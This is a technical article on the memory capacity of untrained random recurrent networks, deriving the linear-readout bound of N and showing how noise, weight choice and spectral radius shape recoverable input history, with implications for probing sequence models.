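# Memory Capacity of Random Recurrent Networks and the Decoding of Past Inputs from Untrained Sequence Models

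## Random recurrent networks, readouts and the question of recoverable history

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the samples of a sound recording, one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with its own activity from the previous step, so its current activity depends on earlier inputs. Training normally sets the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's units, but the networks discussed here have random weights that are never trained. Their activity still carries traces of past inputs, and a simple statistical fit can often recover the inputs from that activity. Memory capacity measures how much of the past such a fit recovers.

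The idea of decoding information from an untrained recurrent network arose independently in engineering and neuroscience. In engineering, training all the weights of a recurrent network was slow and unreliable. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, proposed leaving the weights inside the network at their random values and training only the weights that lead to the output. He described the network's activity as an "echo" of its input history, and such networks became known as echo state networks. In neuroscience, Maass, Natschlaeger and Markram (2002), in *Real-time Computing Without Stable States*, asked how a generic circuit of spiking neurons could process a continuous stream of changing input in real time. Many earlier models of memory relied on attractors, stable patterns of activity into which a circuit settles to hold an item.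 Maass et al. argued that activity that never settles also carries information about past stimuli, and that separate readout neurons can extract what a task requires.

Both papers concluded that a circuit can hold the history a task depends on without being built or trained for that task, as long as the readout is trained. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks*, find precursors in models of brain circuits from the 1990s and date the common name, reservoir computing, to 2007. The reservoir is the fixed network that the readout draws on. Jaeger defined memory capacity in a separate technical report on short-term memory, which his tutorial dates to 2001 and Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega date to 2002. Both dates are common in the literature.

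### The state equation

One line describes the whole network:

x(t) = f(W x(t−1) + v s(t))

Here s(t) is the input at step t, for now a single number, and the network state x(t) is the list of activations of the network's N units at that step. The recurrent weights form an N by N matrix W, whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The input weights v are a list of N numbers that set how strongly the input drives each unit. When the input is a list of numbers, as it is for words, a matrix U replaces v. The function f acts on each unit separately. If f leaves its argument unchanged, the network is linear. The usual alternative is tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

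Jaeger gave an early example of a network with fixed random weights and a trained readout. He took 100 tanh units and set each recurrent weight to 0 with probability 0.95, and to +0.4 or −0.4 with probability 0.025 each. The input weights were +1 or −1 at random, a choice he says he made offhand. He fed in a sine wave for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 states, and used linear regression to find the 100 output weights that best mapped the remaining states to a target signal, half the seventh power of the sine. On new data the mean squared error was about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The example shows that a single regression can be the entire training procedure, with no change to W or v. It is not evidence of memory, because the target depends only on the current input.

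In the linear case it is easy to see where the past sits. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

x(t) = v s(t) + W v s(t−1) + W² v s(t−2) + … + Wᵗ x(0)

The input from k steps ago multiplies a fixed N-dimensional vector, Wᵏv, and the state is the sum of these products plus whatever remains of the starting state x(0). Recovering an old input therefore means separating its term from the rest of the sum.

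### The echo state property

The last term of that sum is a problem if the starting state influences x(t) forever. The same input history could then produce different states, and no readout could be right for all of them. Jaeger's condition for a usable network, the echo state property, excludes this. A network has the property if only one present state is possible after an input sequence that stretches back indefinitely, which makes the state a function of the input history alone.

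A linear network loses its starting state if and only if the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. If two copies of the network start in different states and receive the same inputs, the inputs cancel when one state is subtracted from the other. The difference between the states therefore obeys d(t) = W d(t−1), so after t steps it equals Wᵗ d(0). The powers of W shrink to zero exactly when all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

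"Eventually" is literal here, because a gap can grow before it shrinks. In a network of two units, where each keeps half of its own activation and the second also feeds the first with weight 10, the spectral radius is 0.5. Yet a gap of 1 in the second unit becomes a gap of 10 in the first after one step, is still 10 after two and is 7.5 after three, before dying away. The spectral radius governs the long run, while the largest singular value of W is the most that W can stretch any vector in a single step.

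The difference matters for tanh units, because the powers of W no longer fully determine how the network behaves. Jaeger proved that a largest singular value below 1 guarantees the echo state property, since W then shrinks the gap between any two states at every step and tanh never widens it. He also proved that a spectral radius above 1 destroys the property if zero is among the possible inputs. Most people use a rule that falls between these two results, a spectral radius below 1, which Jaeger offered for tanh units only as a rule that had worked in every experiment so far. Later accounts often omit the condition about zero input. *A Review of Designs and Applications of Echo State Networks* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2020), for instance, lists a spectral radius below 1 as a necessary condition. Jaeger's own counterexample is a single tanh unit that feeds itself with weight 2. With no input,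 it can rest at either of two opposite values, so its input history does not determine its state. If the input always lies between 3 and 4, the unit works on the flat part of the tanh curve, gaps between states shrink at every step, and the property holds.

### Readouts, lags and memory capacity

A readout maps the network state to a target. Unless otherwise stated, it is linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of the activations. A probe has the same form, but researchers fit it to test whether some piece of information can be decoded from a model's internal state, rather than to use its output. Probes for words are usually classifiers scored by accuracy, which is one reason their results are not directly comparable with memory capacity results.

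To measure memory, the target is the input itself at an earlier step. The lag k is the number of steps back, so lag 0 is the current input and lag 1 the one before it. For each lag a separate regression finds the readout whose output yₖ(t) comes closest to s(t−k) in mean squared error. The squared correlation between the two is their covariance squared, divided by the product of their variances. It equals 1 for perfect recall and 0 when the state holds no linear trace of that input. For the best linear readout it also equals the share of the input's variance that the readout recovers, or 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance. Its value at lag k is the memory function m(k). Memory capacity, MC, is the total:

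MC = m(0) + m(1) + m(2) + …

The definition assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Otherwise, a readout could score at lag 5 through that input's correlation with the input at lag 4. The score must also be computed on data that was not used to fit the readout. A readout with 100 weights, fitted to 1,000 targets unrelated to the state, still reaches a squared correlation of about 0.1 on those same targets, and 0.1 summed over several hundred lags would obscure the true capacity.

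Papers disagree about the lag at which the sum begins. Jaeger's *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* (2002) starts at lag 1, as do Sun and colleagues. White, Lee and Sompolinsky's *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2004) starts at lag 0, and MC here means the sum from lag 0. Jaeger leaves out lag 0 because his output units may also connect directly to the input, in which case reproducing the current input takes no memory. The two totals differ by m(0), which is at most 1. This difference is negligible for a network of 400 units but can cause confusion for a network of three.

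MC also does not measure how memory is distributed across lags. A capacity of 10 might mean ten inputs recalled perfectly or twenty recalled with m(k) = 1/2, so determining how far back a probe can recover inputs requires the shape of m(k) as well as its sum. White and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the temporal capacity, defined as the smallest lag at which m(k) falls below one half.

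### A three-unit delay line

The smallest useful example needs no randomness. Let three linear units form a chain. The input enters unit 1 with weight 1, unit 1 feeds unit 2 with weight 1, unit 2 feeds unit 3 with weight 1, and there are no other connections. Every activation moves one place along at each step, and the activation of unit 3 disappears. Starting from zero and feeding in 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 gives these states:

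| Step | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

The readouts for lags 0, 1 and 2 have weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each recovers its input exactly, so m(0) = m(1) = m(2) = 1. By step 4 the first input, 0.3, has left the network. The inputs are independent, so the three that remain give no information about it. The best guess is then the average input, and m(3) = 0. The memory capacity is 3, or 2 if counting starts at lag 1. All the eigenvalues of this W are zero, and the starting state vanishes after exactly three steps. The spectral radius is therefore a poor guide to the length of memory, because here it has its smallest possible value, zero, and the chain still holds as many inputs as it has units.

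If the two links in the chain are weakened from 1 to 0.5, the state becomes s(t), half of s(t−1) and a quarter of s(t−2), and readout weights of 1, 2 and 4 recover the inputs exactly. Decay alone therefore loses no information, as long as the readout can amplify what is left. In a chain of 100 units, the last readout weight would have to be 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, which is too large for any real computation to rely on.

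A delay line may look like a cheat, because each unit stores one input in plain view. White and colleagues remove that feature with what they call a distributed shift register, in which the inputs lie along arbitrary perpendicular directions in the space of states and no longer in single units. With three units one can choose the directions so that

- unit 1 holds s(t)/√3 + s(t−1)/√2 + s(t−2)/√6
- unit 2 holds s(t)/√3 − s(t−1)/√2 + s(t−2)/√6
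- unit 3 holds s(t)/√3 − 2s(t−2)/√6

Each unit on its own is a mixture of past inputs, but subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 and dividing by √2 leaves only s(t−1). The capacity is still 3. Linear regression finds such combinations automatically, so a readout can succeed even when no single unit represents a particular input.

In a network with random weights, the directions Wᵏv are not perpendicular, and recall worsens gradually with delay. Jaeger's tutorial gives an example with 20 units, a spectral radius of 0.8 and inputs drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, which have a variance of about 0.083. He trained readouts on 200 states for delays of 4, 8, 16 and 20 steps, and their mean squared errors on test data were 0.0000047, 0.00070, 0.040 and 0.12. The readouts recovered nearly all of the variance at delays 4 and 8 and roughly half at delay 16. At delay 20 the error exceeds the variance,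 so always guessing zero would have done better.

### Probes on networks that learned nothing

Probes fitted to the internal states of untrained recurrent networks with random weights recover earlier words and the length of the sentence. Successful probing of a trained language model therefore does not by itself show that training taught the model to represent what the probe decodes, although researchers tend to treat it as evidence of this.

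Memory theory seems to predict this in outline, since the delay line and Jaeger's 20 random units both retain inputs without any training of W or v. Jaeger also showed that for i.i.d. input the memory capacity is at most N, and N runs to hundreds or thousands in the networks that researchers probe, which appears to be enough to retain a sentence. But the definitions above assume that inputs are independent numbers, and the cleanest results also assume linear units and exact arithmetic. A text encoder has saturating units and finite precision, each input is a word represented by a long vector, and neighbouring words predict one another. Some of these departures ought to shorten the recoverable history. The last could make it appear longer, because a probe may predict an earlier word from a later one.

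Sentence length is even harder to explain. It is not the input at any lag, so m(k) does not apply to it directly. The echo state property also seems to count against recovering it, because once the effect of the starting state has washed out, the state need not contain information about how many steps have passed since the start. If a probe recovers length from a network with random weights, either the starting state still has an effect at the end of an ordinary sentence or the inputs themselves contain information about length. For words, the open question is how many steps back a probe should succeed because of random weights alone, given the size of the network, its weights and the text it processes.

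## Why a linear readout recovers at most N inputs' worth of history

The state of a linear network contains a term for every past input, but a linear readout can recover at most N inputs' worth of that history. Without noise, a linear network reaches this limit for almost any choice of random weights. The proof uses the unrolled state, a least-squares fit and one fact about matrices.

Suppose that the inputs are i.i.d. with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the network has run long enough for its starting state to die away. (Any other variance would rescale the state and the target together and cancel from the result.) What remains of the unrolled state is

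x(t) = v s(t) + Wv s(t−1) + W²v s(t−2) + …

### The best readout for one lag

Two unconnected units are enough to show the difficulty. Unit 1 keeps 0.8 of its activation at each step, unit 2 keeps 0.5, and the input enters both with weight 1. Unit 1 holds s(t) + 0.8 s(t−1) + 0.64 s(t−2) + …, and unit 2 holds s(t) + 0.5 s(t−1) + 0.25 s(t−2) + …. Neither unit holds any input separately from the others. The squared correlation with the current input is 0.36 for unit 1 and 0.75 for unit 2. A weighted sum of the two should correlate better, and the calculation below finds the best weights.

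Let u be the list of N readout weights for lag k. The readout's output is uᵀx(t), the sum of the products of weights and activations, where the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Its mean squared error against the target s(t−k) is

uᵀCu − 2uᵀp + 1

Here C is the state covariance, the N by N matrix of the average products of every pair of activations, and p is the list of average products of each activation with s(t−k). Independence makes both easy to find. The average product of two different inputs is zero, so when s(t−k) multiplies the unrolled state and one averages the result, only the term containing s(t−k) itself survives. Therefore p = Wᵏv. The same cancellation gives

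C = vvᵀ + (Wv)(Wv)ᵀ + (W²v)(W²v)ᵀ + …

where aaᵀ stands for the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th elements of a.

The error is a quadratic function of u, and its slope is zero where Cu = Wᵏv. If C has an inverse, the best readout is

u = C⁻¹Wᵏv

With these weights the error becomes 1 − (Wᵏv)ᵀC⁻¹(Wᵏv). The input's variance is 1, so

m(k) = (Wᵏv)ᵀ C⁻¹ (Wᵏv)

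White and colleagues obtain the same expression from a slightly different definition, the average product of the past input and its reconstruction. The two definitions give the same value for the best readout.

The inverse of C separates one input from the others. A readout with weights Wᵏv would point in the direction that s(t−k) contributes to the state, but it would also pick up every other input whose direction overlaps with that one. C⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which the state varies a lot and increases it on directions in which the state varies little. In the two-unit network, the best readout for lag 0 has weights of −0.36 on unit 1 and 1.2 on unit 2. Unit 1 carries more of the old inputs, so subtracting some of it from unit 2 removes part of their contribution. The share recovered rises from 0.75 to m(0) = 0.84, and the next four values of m(k) are 0.23, 0.20, 0.19 and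 0.16.

### The sum over all lags

The total follows from a property of the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For any vector a and matrix M, the number aᵀMa equals the trace of M(aaᵀ). Each m(k) has this form, with Wᵏv as a and C⁻¹ as M, and the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces. Adding over all lags therefore gives

m(0) + m(1) + m(2) + … = trace of C⁻¹ [vvᵀ + (Wv)(Wv)ᵀ + (W²v)(W²v)ᵀ + …]

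The bracketed expression equals C, so the right-hand side is the trace of C⁻¹C. This is the N × N identity matrix, whose trace is N, so MC = N.

The argument does not use the size of W or how quickly the network forgets. In the two-unit network, m(k) = 1.44 × 0.64ᵏ − 3.6 × 0.4ᵏ + 3 × 0.25ᵏ. Summed over all lags, the three terms give 4, −6 and 4, for a total of 2. A single unit that keeps a fraction λ of its activation at each step has m(k) = (1 − λ²)λ²ᵏ. The first two values are 0.75 and 0.19 with λ = 0.5, and 0.19 and 0.15 with λ = 0.9, but both series sum to 1.

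A change of coordinates explains why the total capacity is N. We can form N weighted sums of the activations, each with variance 1 and uncorrelated with the others. A linear readout can work from these sums as well as from the original activations. Each past input accounts for a share of the variance of each sum, and the shares for any one sum add up to 1. The value m(k) is the total of the shares that s(t−k) has in all N sums, so adding m(k) over all past inputs gives N. Noise in the units would account for some of the variance, which is why it lowers the total.

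A perfectly recovered input uses one whole direction of the state. For lag k, the best readout outputs m(k) times the input it should recover, plus a mixture of other inputs with variance m(k)(1 − m(k)). In the two-unit network at lag 0, that is 0.84 times the current input plus a mixture with variance 0.13. At m(k) = 1 the mixture vanishes, so no other input contributes to that direction. An input with m(k) = 0.2 uses a fifth of a direction, so five such inputs use as much of the state as one perfectly recovered input.

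### The same limit for nonlinear networks

The trace proof requires linear units because it uses the unrolled state, but Jaeger's upper bound also holds for nonlinear units. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) prove it in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* for any network whose state is a function of the input history, whether the weights are random or trained.

Their proof begins with the same change of coordinates, which is possible for nonlinear units as long as C is invertible. It gives N uncorrelated combinations of the activations, each with variance 1. When predictors are uncorrelated, the share of a target's variance that linear regression recovers is the sum of the squared correlations between the target and each predictor. So m(k) is the sum of the squared correlations between s(t−k) and each of the N combinations.

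Because correlation is symmetric, the squared correlation between a combination and a past input is also the share of the combination's variance that a linear function of that input accounts for. The inputs are uncorrelated with one another too, so for any one combination these shares add up to at most 1. With N combinations, the sum over all lags is at most N.

In a linear network, the past inputs account for all the variance in every combination, so the bound becomes an equality. The activation of a tanh unit also depends on powers and products of past inputs. The product s(t)s(t−1), for example, correlates with neither s(t) nor s(t−1) when inputs are independent with mean 0. Variance from such terms does not count toward memory capacity, although a readout trained on other targets may be able to use it.

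Training therefore cannot raise the limit. A network with 500 units has a capacity of at most 500 for independent inputs, whether or not it has been trained. Training can bring a nonlinear network closer to the limit or change which lags make up the total.

The proof depends on the readout being linear. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a single linear unit keeps a third of its activation at each step. Its state is s(t) + s(t−1)/3 + s(t−2)/9 + …. The older terms sum to at most 1/2 in absolute value, so the sign of the state is the current input. Subtracting that input and multiplying by 3 gives the previous state, whose sign is the previous input. In exact arithmetic, repeating this recovers the entire history from one number. The best linear readouts of the same unit give m(0) = 0.89 and m(1) = 0.10, and the total over all delays is 1. The limit of N therefore applies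 to linear readouts but not to probes with nonlinear layers.

The proof also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated. Gonon and colleagues obtain a larger bound for correlated inputs such as text, where neighbouring words are related.

### When a linear network reaches N

The trace proof assumed that C has an inverse. It has one exactly when the vectors v, Wv, W²v, …, Wᴺ⁻¹v are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Control theorists call this Kalman's controllability condition, because it also determines whether some sequence of inputs can steer the state to any chosen point. The list can stop at Wᴺ⁻¹v because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Wᴺ is a weighted sum of lower powers of W, so later vectors add no new directions.

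If only r of the N vectors are independent, the state stays in an r-dimensional subspace. Within that subspace, the trace argument gives a capacity of r, which is the rank of the matrix whose columns are v, Wv, …, Wᴺ⁻¹v. Jaeger had shown that the capacity is N exactly when this matrix has full rank. Gonon and colleagues proved the general statement, which they describe as long-standing "folklore" in reservoir computing. Their theorem assumes that W, restricted to the subspace the state can reach, has a full set of eigenvectors and no zero eigenvalues. The three-unit delay line violates both assumptions and still has a capacity of 3. The trace argument also covers this case because the argument needs only the inverse of C.

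Capacity falls below N when units duplicate each other. If 100 units each keep 0.9 of their activation at each step and have no connections to one another, every unit holds the same weighted sum of past inputs up to a constant factor, so the network's capacity is 1. Capacity also falls below N when the input never reaches some units. If three unconnected units keep 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of their activations and the input enters only the first two, the third stays at zero and the capacity is 2.

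This last network is also a counterexample to one published version of the condition. For a W with distinct eigenvalues, *Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2024) lists as an equivalent requirement that W has full rank and v is neither zero nor an eigenvector of W. The three-unit network has distinct eigenvalues and meets this requirement, but it still loses a dimension. The requirement is sufficient with two units, but in larger networks v must have a nonzero component along every eigenvector.

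These problems almost never occur with random weights. Ballarin and colleagues restate a theorem from earlier work by Grigoryeva and others: if one draws every entry of W and v independently, from distributions in which no single value has positive probability, the N vectors are linearly independent with probability 1. The vectors are dependent only when the determinant of the matrix they form is zero. That determinant is a polynomial in the entries of W and v, and it is not zero everywhere, because it equals 1 for the delay line. Such random draws have probability 0 of landing on a zero of a polynomial that is not zero everywhere. Rescaling W to a chosen spectral radius only multiplies the vectors by nonzero constants, so they remain independent.

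Ballarin and colleagues conclude that there is no theoretical reason to search for random linear networks with larger capacity, because the capacity is already N. They mention proposals to increase it by making W sparse or by choosing W to have large eigenvalues on average. Measured capacities often fall short of N, which they attribute to numerical error. Vectors that are linearly independent in exact arithmetic can be so nearly parallel that they are numerically indistinguishable.

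The theorem does not cover weights drawn from a few fixed values, which are common in practice, as in Jaeger's 100-unit network with recurrent weights of 0, +0.4 or −0.4. Each unit has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006, of receiving no recurrent connections, and in about 12% of networks built this way at least two units receive none. Those units depend only on the current input, with weight +1 or −1, so their states are identical up to sign. This usually removes only one of the 100 dimensions.

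### Why the input weights drop out

Ballarin and colleagues prove that the input weights v of a linear network do not affect the share m(k) recovered at any lag k, or the total, as long as W has distinct eigenvalues and v meets the controllability condition.

The two-unit network shows why. If the input enters unit 2 with weight 10 instead of 1, every activation of that unit becomes ten times larger. The best readout for lag 0 reduces its weight on unit 2 from 1.2 to 0.12, and its output does not change. In other linear networks with distinct eigenvalues, the components of the state along the eigenvectors of W behave the same way. Each component evolves separately, like an unconnected unit, and v only sets its scale. A linear readout can undo any rescaling except multiplication by zero, which controllability rules out.

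The remaining formula contains only the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of W. Let L be the N by N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 1/(1 − λᵢλ̄ⱼ), where the bar denotes the complex conjugate, and let ℓₖ be the column of the k-th powers λ₁ᵏ, …, λ_Nᵏ. Then m(k) = ℓₖ* L⁻¹ ℓₖ, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Two linear networks with the same distinct eigenvalues therefore have the same memory function, even if their connection weights differ.

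This holds only without noise. Ballarin and colleagues point out that the input weights do affect Fisher memory, which measures how much small changes in past inputs shift the distribution of a noisy state. Weak input weights make the signal small, and a readout that amplifies the signal also amplifies any noise.

### The cyclic network

In a cyclic network, the delay line's last unit connects back to its first, so the N units form a ring. Every connection has the same weight r, which is also the spectral radius. Each input enters only at unit 1, then moves one place along the ring at each step and shrinks by the factor r. After N steps it is back at unit 1, where it adds to the newest input.

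With N = 10 and r = 0.9, unit 1 holds s(t) + 0.349 s(t−10) + 0.122 s(t−20) + …, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.349. The other nine units hold similar sums for the other lags, on a smaller scale. No input appears in two units, so the activations are uncorrelated, C is diagonal, and the best readout for any lag uses a single unit. The variance of unit 1 is 1 + 0.122 + 0.015 + …, or about 1.138. The current input accounts for 1/1.138 of that variance, so m(0) = 0.88. The input from ten steps back accounts for 0.122/1.138, or 0.11.

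Scale does not affect a squared correlation, so m(k) is the same for all ten lags within each circuit of the ring. It is about 0.88 at lags 0 to 9, 0.11 at lags 10 to 19 and 0.013 at lags 20 to 29. These groups contribute 8.78, 1.07 and 0.13 to the total, and all later lags together contribute 0.02, which brings the sum to 10. In general, an input that has completed q full circuits has m(k) = r²ᴺ𐞥(1 − r²ᴺ).

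Counted from lag 0, the capacity of this network is N for every spectral radius r. Rodan and Tiňo, in *Minimum Complexity Echo State Network*, prove that it is N − (1 − r²ᴺ), which is lower because they count from lag 1 and so leave out m(0) = 1 − r²ᴺ.

For any linear network of full capacity, the totals counted from lag 0 and from lag 1 differ by m(0). Unrolling the state gives C = WCWᵀ + vvᵀ, so C − vvᵀ = WCWᵀ. Taking determinants of both sides gives det(C)(1 − m(0)) = det(W)² det(C), and therefore 1 − m(0) = det(W)². The total from lag 1 is then N − 1 + det(W)², which lies between N − 1 and N. For the ring, det(W)² is r²ᴺ, in agreement with Rodan and Tiňo.

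Jaeger measured a capacity of 19.2 in a network of 20 units with a spectral radius of 0.98, and suggested that numerical error might account for the missing 0.8. Rodan and Tiňo explain the measurement with their formula for ring networks, which gives 19.4. But all the eigenvalues of a ring are as large in magnitude as its spectral radius, whereas most eigenvalues of a typical random matrix are well below it. If Jaeger's matrix was typical, det(W)² was close to zero and the expected capacity was 19.0. His measurement is compatible with either value, since such estimates vary considerably. In Rodan and Tiňo's simulations with 20 linear units, capacity averaged 18.25 over ten runs of a random network (standard deviation 1.46) and 19.48 over ten runs of a ring (standard deviation 1.29).

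Feeding the input to every unit of the ring gives the same m(k), provided that v meets the controllability condition. Regular patterns of input weights can fail this condition. If the ten weights alternate between +1 and −1, moving them one place round the ring only reverses their signs, so Wv = −0.9v. All ten units then hold the same number up to sign, and the capacity is 1. Rodan and Tiňo found in their prediction experiments, most of which used tanh units, that regular sign patterns worsened performance, and they recommend aperiodic ones. An aperiodic pattern does not guarantee full capacity in a linear ring, however. If there are five weights of each sign, the activations always sum to zero and at least one dimension is lost.

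The spectral radius does not change the total for the ring, but it greatly changes how that total is spread over lags. For N = 10:

| Spectral radius | m(k) at lags 0–9 | m(k) at lags 10–19 | m(k) at lags 20–29 | Total from lag 30 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 5.5 |

Each row adds up to 10, apart from rounding. At 0.5 the ring behaves almost exactly like a delay line, retaining the last ten inputs and almost nothing earlier. At 0.99 each input goes round many times before it fades, and more than half of the total comes from inputs at least 30 steps old. No input can be recovered accurately at 0.99, not even the current one. The temporal capacity, the lag k at which m(k) first falls below one half, is 10 for the rings at 0.5 and 0.9 and 0 for the ring at 0.99. A probe for the input 15 steps back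 would still do best on the ring at 0.99, recovering 15% of the variance, compared with 11% at 0.9 and about a millionth at 0.5.

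## How noise, precision and the choice of random weights shorten usable memory

The capacity of N holds for units that compute without error and a readout that can take weights of any size. Real networks round their activations, biological and physical ones also fluctuate, and regressions often penalize large weights. Even tiny imperfections matter because the best readout for an old input usually subtracts nearly equal activations and multiplies the difference by a large number, which enlarges the errors along with the input. How many inputs the readout can still recover depends on W, and the random matrices that most people draw lose far more inputs than random rotations do.

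### What noise takes from the total

White and colleagues derived their results for a linear network with noise in every unit:

x(t) = W x(t−1) + v s(t) + z(t)

The elements of the noise z(t) have mean 0 and variance ε, and are independent of one another, of the inputs and of earlier noise. Because the inputs have variance 1 and v has length 1, each input adds a variance of 1 to the state, all in the direction v. The noise adds ε in each of N orthogonal directions. With N = 400 units and ε = 0.01, the noise adds four times as much variance in total as the input, but only a hundredth as much in the direction v.

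The network carries noise forward in the same way as inputs, so the state covariance has two parts:

C = S + εCₙ

Here S = vvᵀ + (Wv)(Wv)ᵀ + … is the covariance of the noiseless network, and Cₙ = I + WWᵀ + W²(W²)ᵀ + … describes how noise accumulates, with I as the identity matrix. The formula for the memory function does not change, but C⁻¹ now has to work on S alone, which equals C − εCₙ. The trace argument that gave N therefore gives

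m(0) + m(1) + m(2) + … = N − ε × trace of C⁻¹Cₙ

Noise lowers a single unit's capacity only slightly, from 1 to 1/(1 + ε), or 0.99 for ε = 0.01, and every lag loses the same proportion. The same noise lowers the capacity of the two-unit network from the previous section, whose units keep 0.8 and 0.5 of their activations, from 2 to 1.93. This is almost four times the loss of two separate units that each hold their own input, because the network's two activations have a correlation of 0.87 and the readout must rely on the small difference between them.

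### A noisy delay line

In a delay line the noise is easy to follow. Let every link have strength √α, so that an input's variance shrinks by the factor α at each step. After k steps the input sits in unit k + 1 with variance αᵏ. That unit also holds the noise that entered there at the current step, the noise that entered one unit earlier at the previous step, and so on back to unit 1. These contributions add up to ε(1 + α + … + αᵏ). The input's share of the total variance is

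m(k) = αᵏ / (αᵏ + η(1 − αᵏ⁺¹)), where η = ε/(1 − α)

for lags 0 to N − 1, and zero after that. White and colleagues derive the same formula for their distributed shift register.

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.9, m(k) first falls below one half at lag 23. Stronger links help at every lag, because later noise enters at full strength however much the input has faded. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches 1/(1 + ε(k + 1)), which for ε = 0.01 stays at one half or above up to lag 99 if the line has at least 100 units. In the same limit, with 400 units and ε = 0.0001, even the oldest input would keep 96% of its variance.

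White and colleagues generally define α as the square of the spectral radius. The delay line is an exception because its eigenvalues are all zero, so for it α is the square of the link strength. White and colleagues exclude links stronger than 1 because activity would grow exponentially along the line, although the line would still forget its starting state after N steps.

### Random rotations

A delay line requires a precise design. To test whether less specialized matrices would also work, White and colleagues used W = √α O, where O is a random orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so each input again loses a fraction 1 − α of its variance per step. Its direction is now random. The directions of any two past inputs are nearly perpendicular when N is large, with a typical overlap of about 1/√N, but these small overlaps add up over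 a long history.

An exact average over random O is difficult because the vectors v, Ov, O²v and so on all depend on the same matrix. White and colleagues instead use what physicists call an annealed approximation, which treats W and v as if the network drew them afresh at each step. The direction of the input at lag k is then independent of all the others. Separating that input's own term from C leads to

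m(k) = αᵏq / (1 + αᵏq)

where q is the average of the diagonal entries of C⁻¹. The sum rule fixes its value, because for these matrices Cₙ is simply I/(1 − α):

1 = (m(0) + m(1) + m(2) + …)/N + ηq

If the noise and α stay fixed while N grows, the sum of m(k) stays finite and the first term on the right vanishes. Then q = 1/η and

m(k) = αᵏ / (αᵏ + η)

The number of units has dropped out. A larger network gains nothing once it is large compared with the capacity that the noise allows. The formula gives these values for ε = 0.01:

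| α | Spectral radius | m(0) | m(10) | m(20) | m(30) | First lag with m(k) below 1/2 | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 22 | 23.2 |
| 0.973 | 0.986 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 37 | 48.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1 | 69.2 |

At α = 0.9 the accumulated noise η is 0.1, and m(k) falls to one half when 0.9ᵏ = 0.1, at about 22 steps. The best α is about 0.973, which extends this to about 37 steps. Inputs fade too fast when α is smaller, while a larger α makes the network retain old noise for longer, until at α = 0.99 the readout recovers only half the variance of the current input. For small ε, White and colleagues put the best α at about 1 − eε and the longest reach at about 1/(eε) steps, where e is about 2.718. The total capacity keeps rising with α, but at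 α = 0.99 it comes entirely from poorly recovered inputs.

These values are for very large networks. In a network with 400 units and α = 0.973, the sum of m(k) makes up about a ninth of the first equation for q, and the crossing moves from lag 37 to about lag 32.

Reach can still grow in proportion to N if ε and 1 − α both shrink in proportion to 1/N. The noise in each unit can stay fixed while ε shrinks, because ε is the noise variance after the input vector v is scaled to length 1. If every unit has an input weight of +1 or −1, v has length √N, and noise of variance 0.01 in each unit corresponds to ε = 0.01/N. The network also needs α close to 1, but reach falls if α is too close. In a network of 400 units with ε = 0.0001, White and colleagues found the longest reach at α = 0.98, where the annealed formula gives about 222 steps. Even with vanishing noise, the best α stays below 1, because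 old inputs interfere with recent ones, as they did in the ring with spectral radius 0.99.

The approximation agreed well with simulations except when α was very close to 1. White and colleagues report that it breaks down when N(1 − α) is below about 10. The best α in their example gives 8, so the approximation is least reliable near the optimum. They also deleted units from orthogonal networks. Reach changed little if they then retrained the readout, but dropped substantially if they did not. A plain delay line, by contrast, loses everything beyond a missing unit.

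### The Fisher memory curve

Two things limit m(k): noise, and the other inputs, which the readout must separate from the one it wants. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, introduced a measure that isolates the noise. Their Fisher memory curve J(k) is the Fisher information that the state carries about the input at lag k. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability distribution of the state changes when one changes that input slightly and keeps the rest of the input history fixed. For a linear network with Gaussian noise, the state has covariance εCₙ around a mean that the inputs determine, and

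J(k) = (Wᵏv)ᵀ (εCₙ)⁻¹ (Wᵏv)

The formula for J(k) resembles the one for m(k), with the noise covariance in place of the full state covariance. J(k) therefore depends only on the network and its noise, not on the inputs' statistics. Its reciprocal is the error variance of the best unbiased estimate of the input at lag k when every other input is known.

A reader of the state who lacks that knowledge cannot do better. Combining J(k) with the prior fact that the input has variance 1 leaves an error variance of 1/(1 + J(k)), so for any linear network

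m(k) ≤ J(k) / (1 + J(k))

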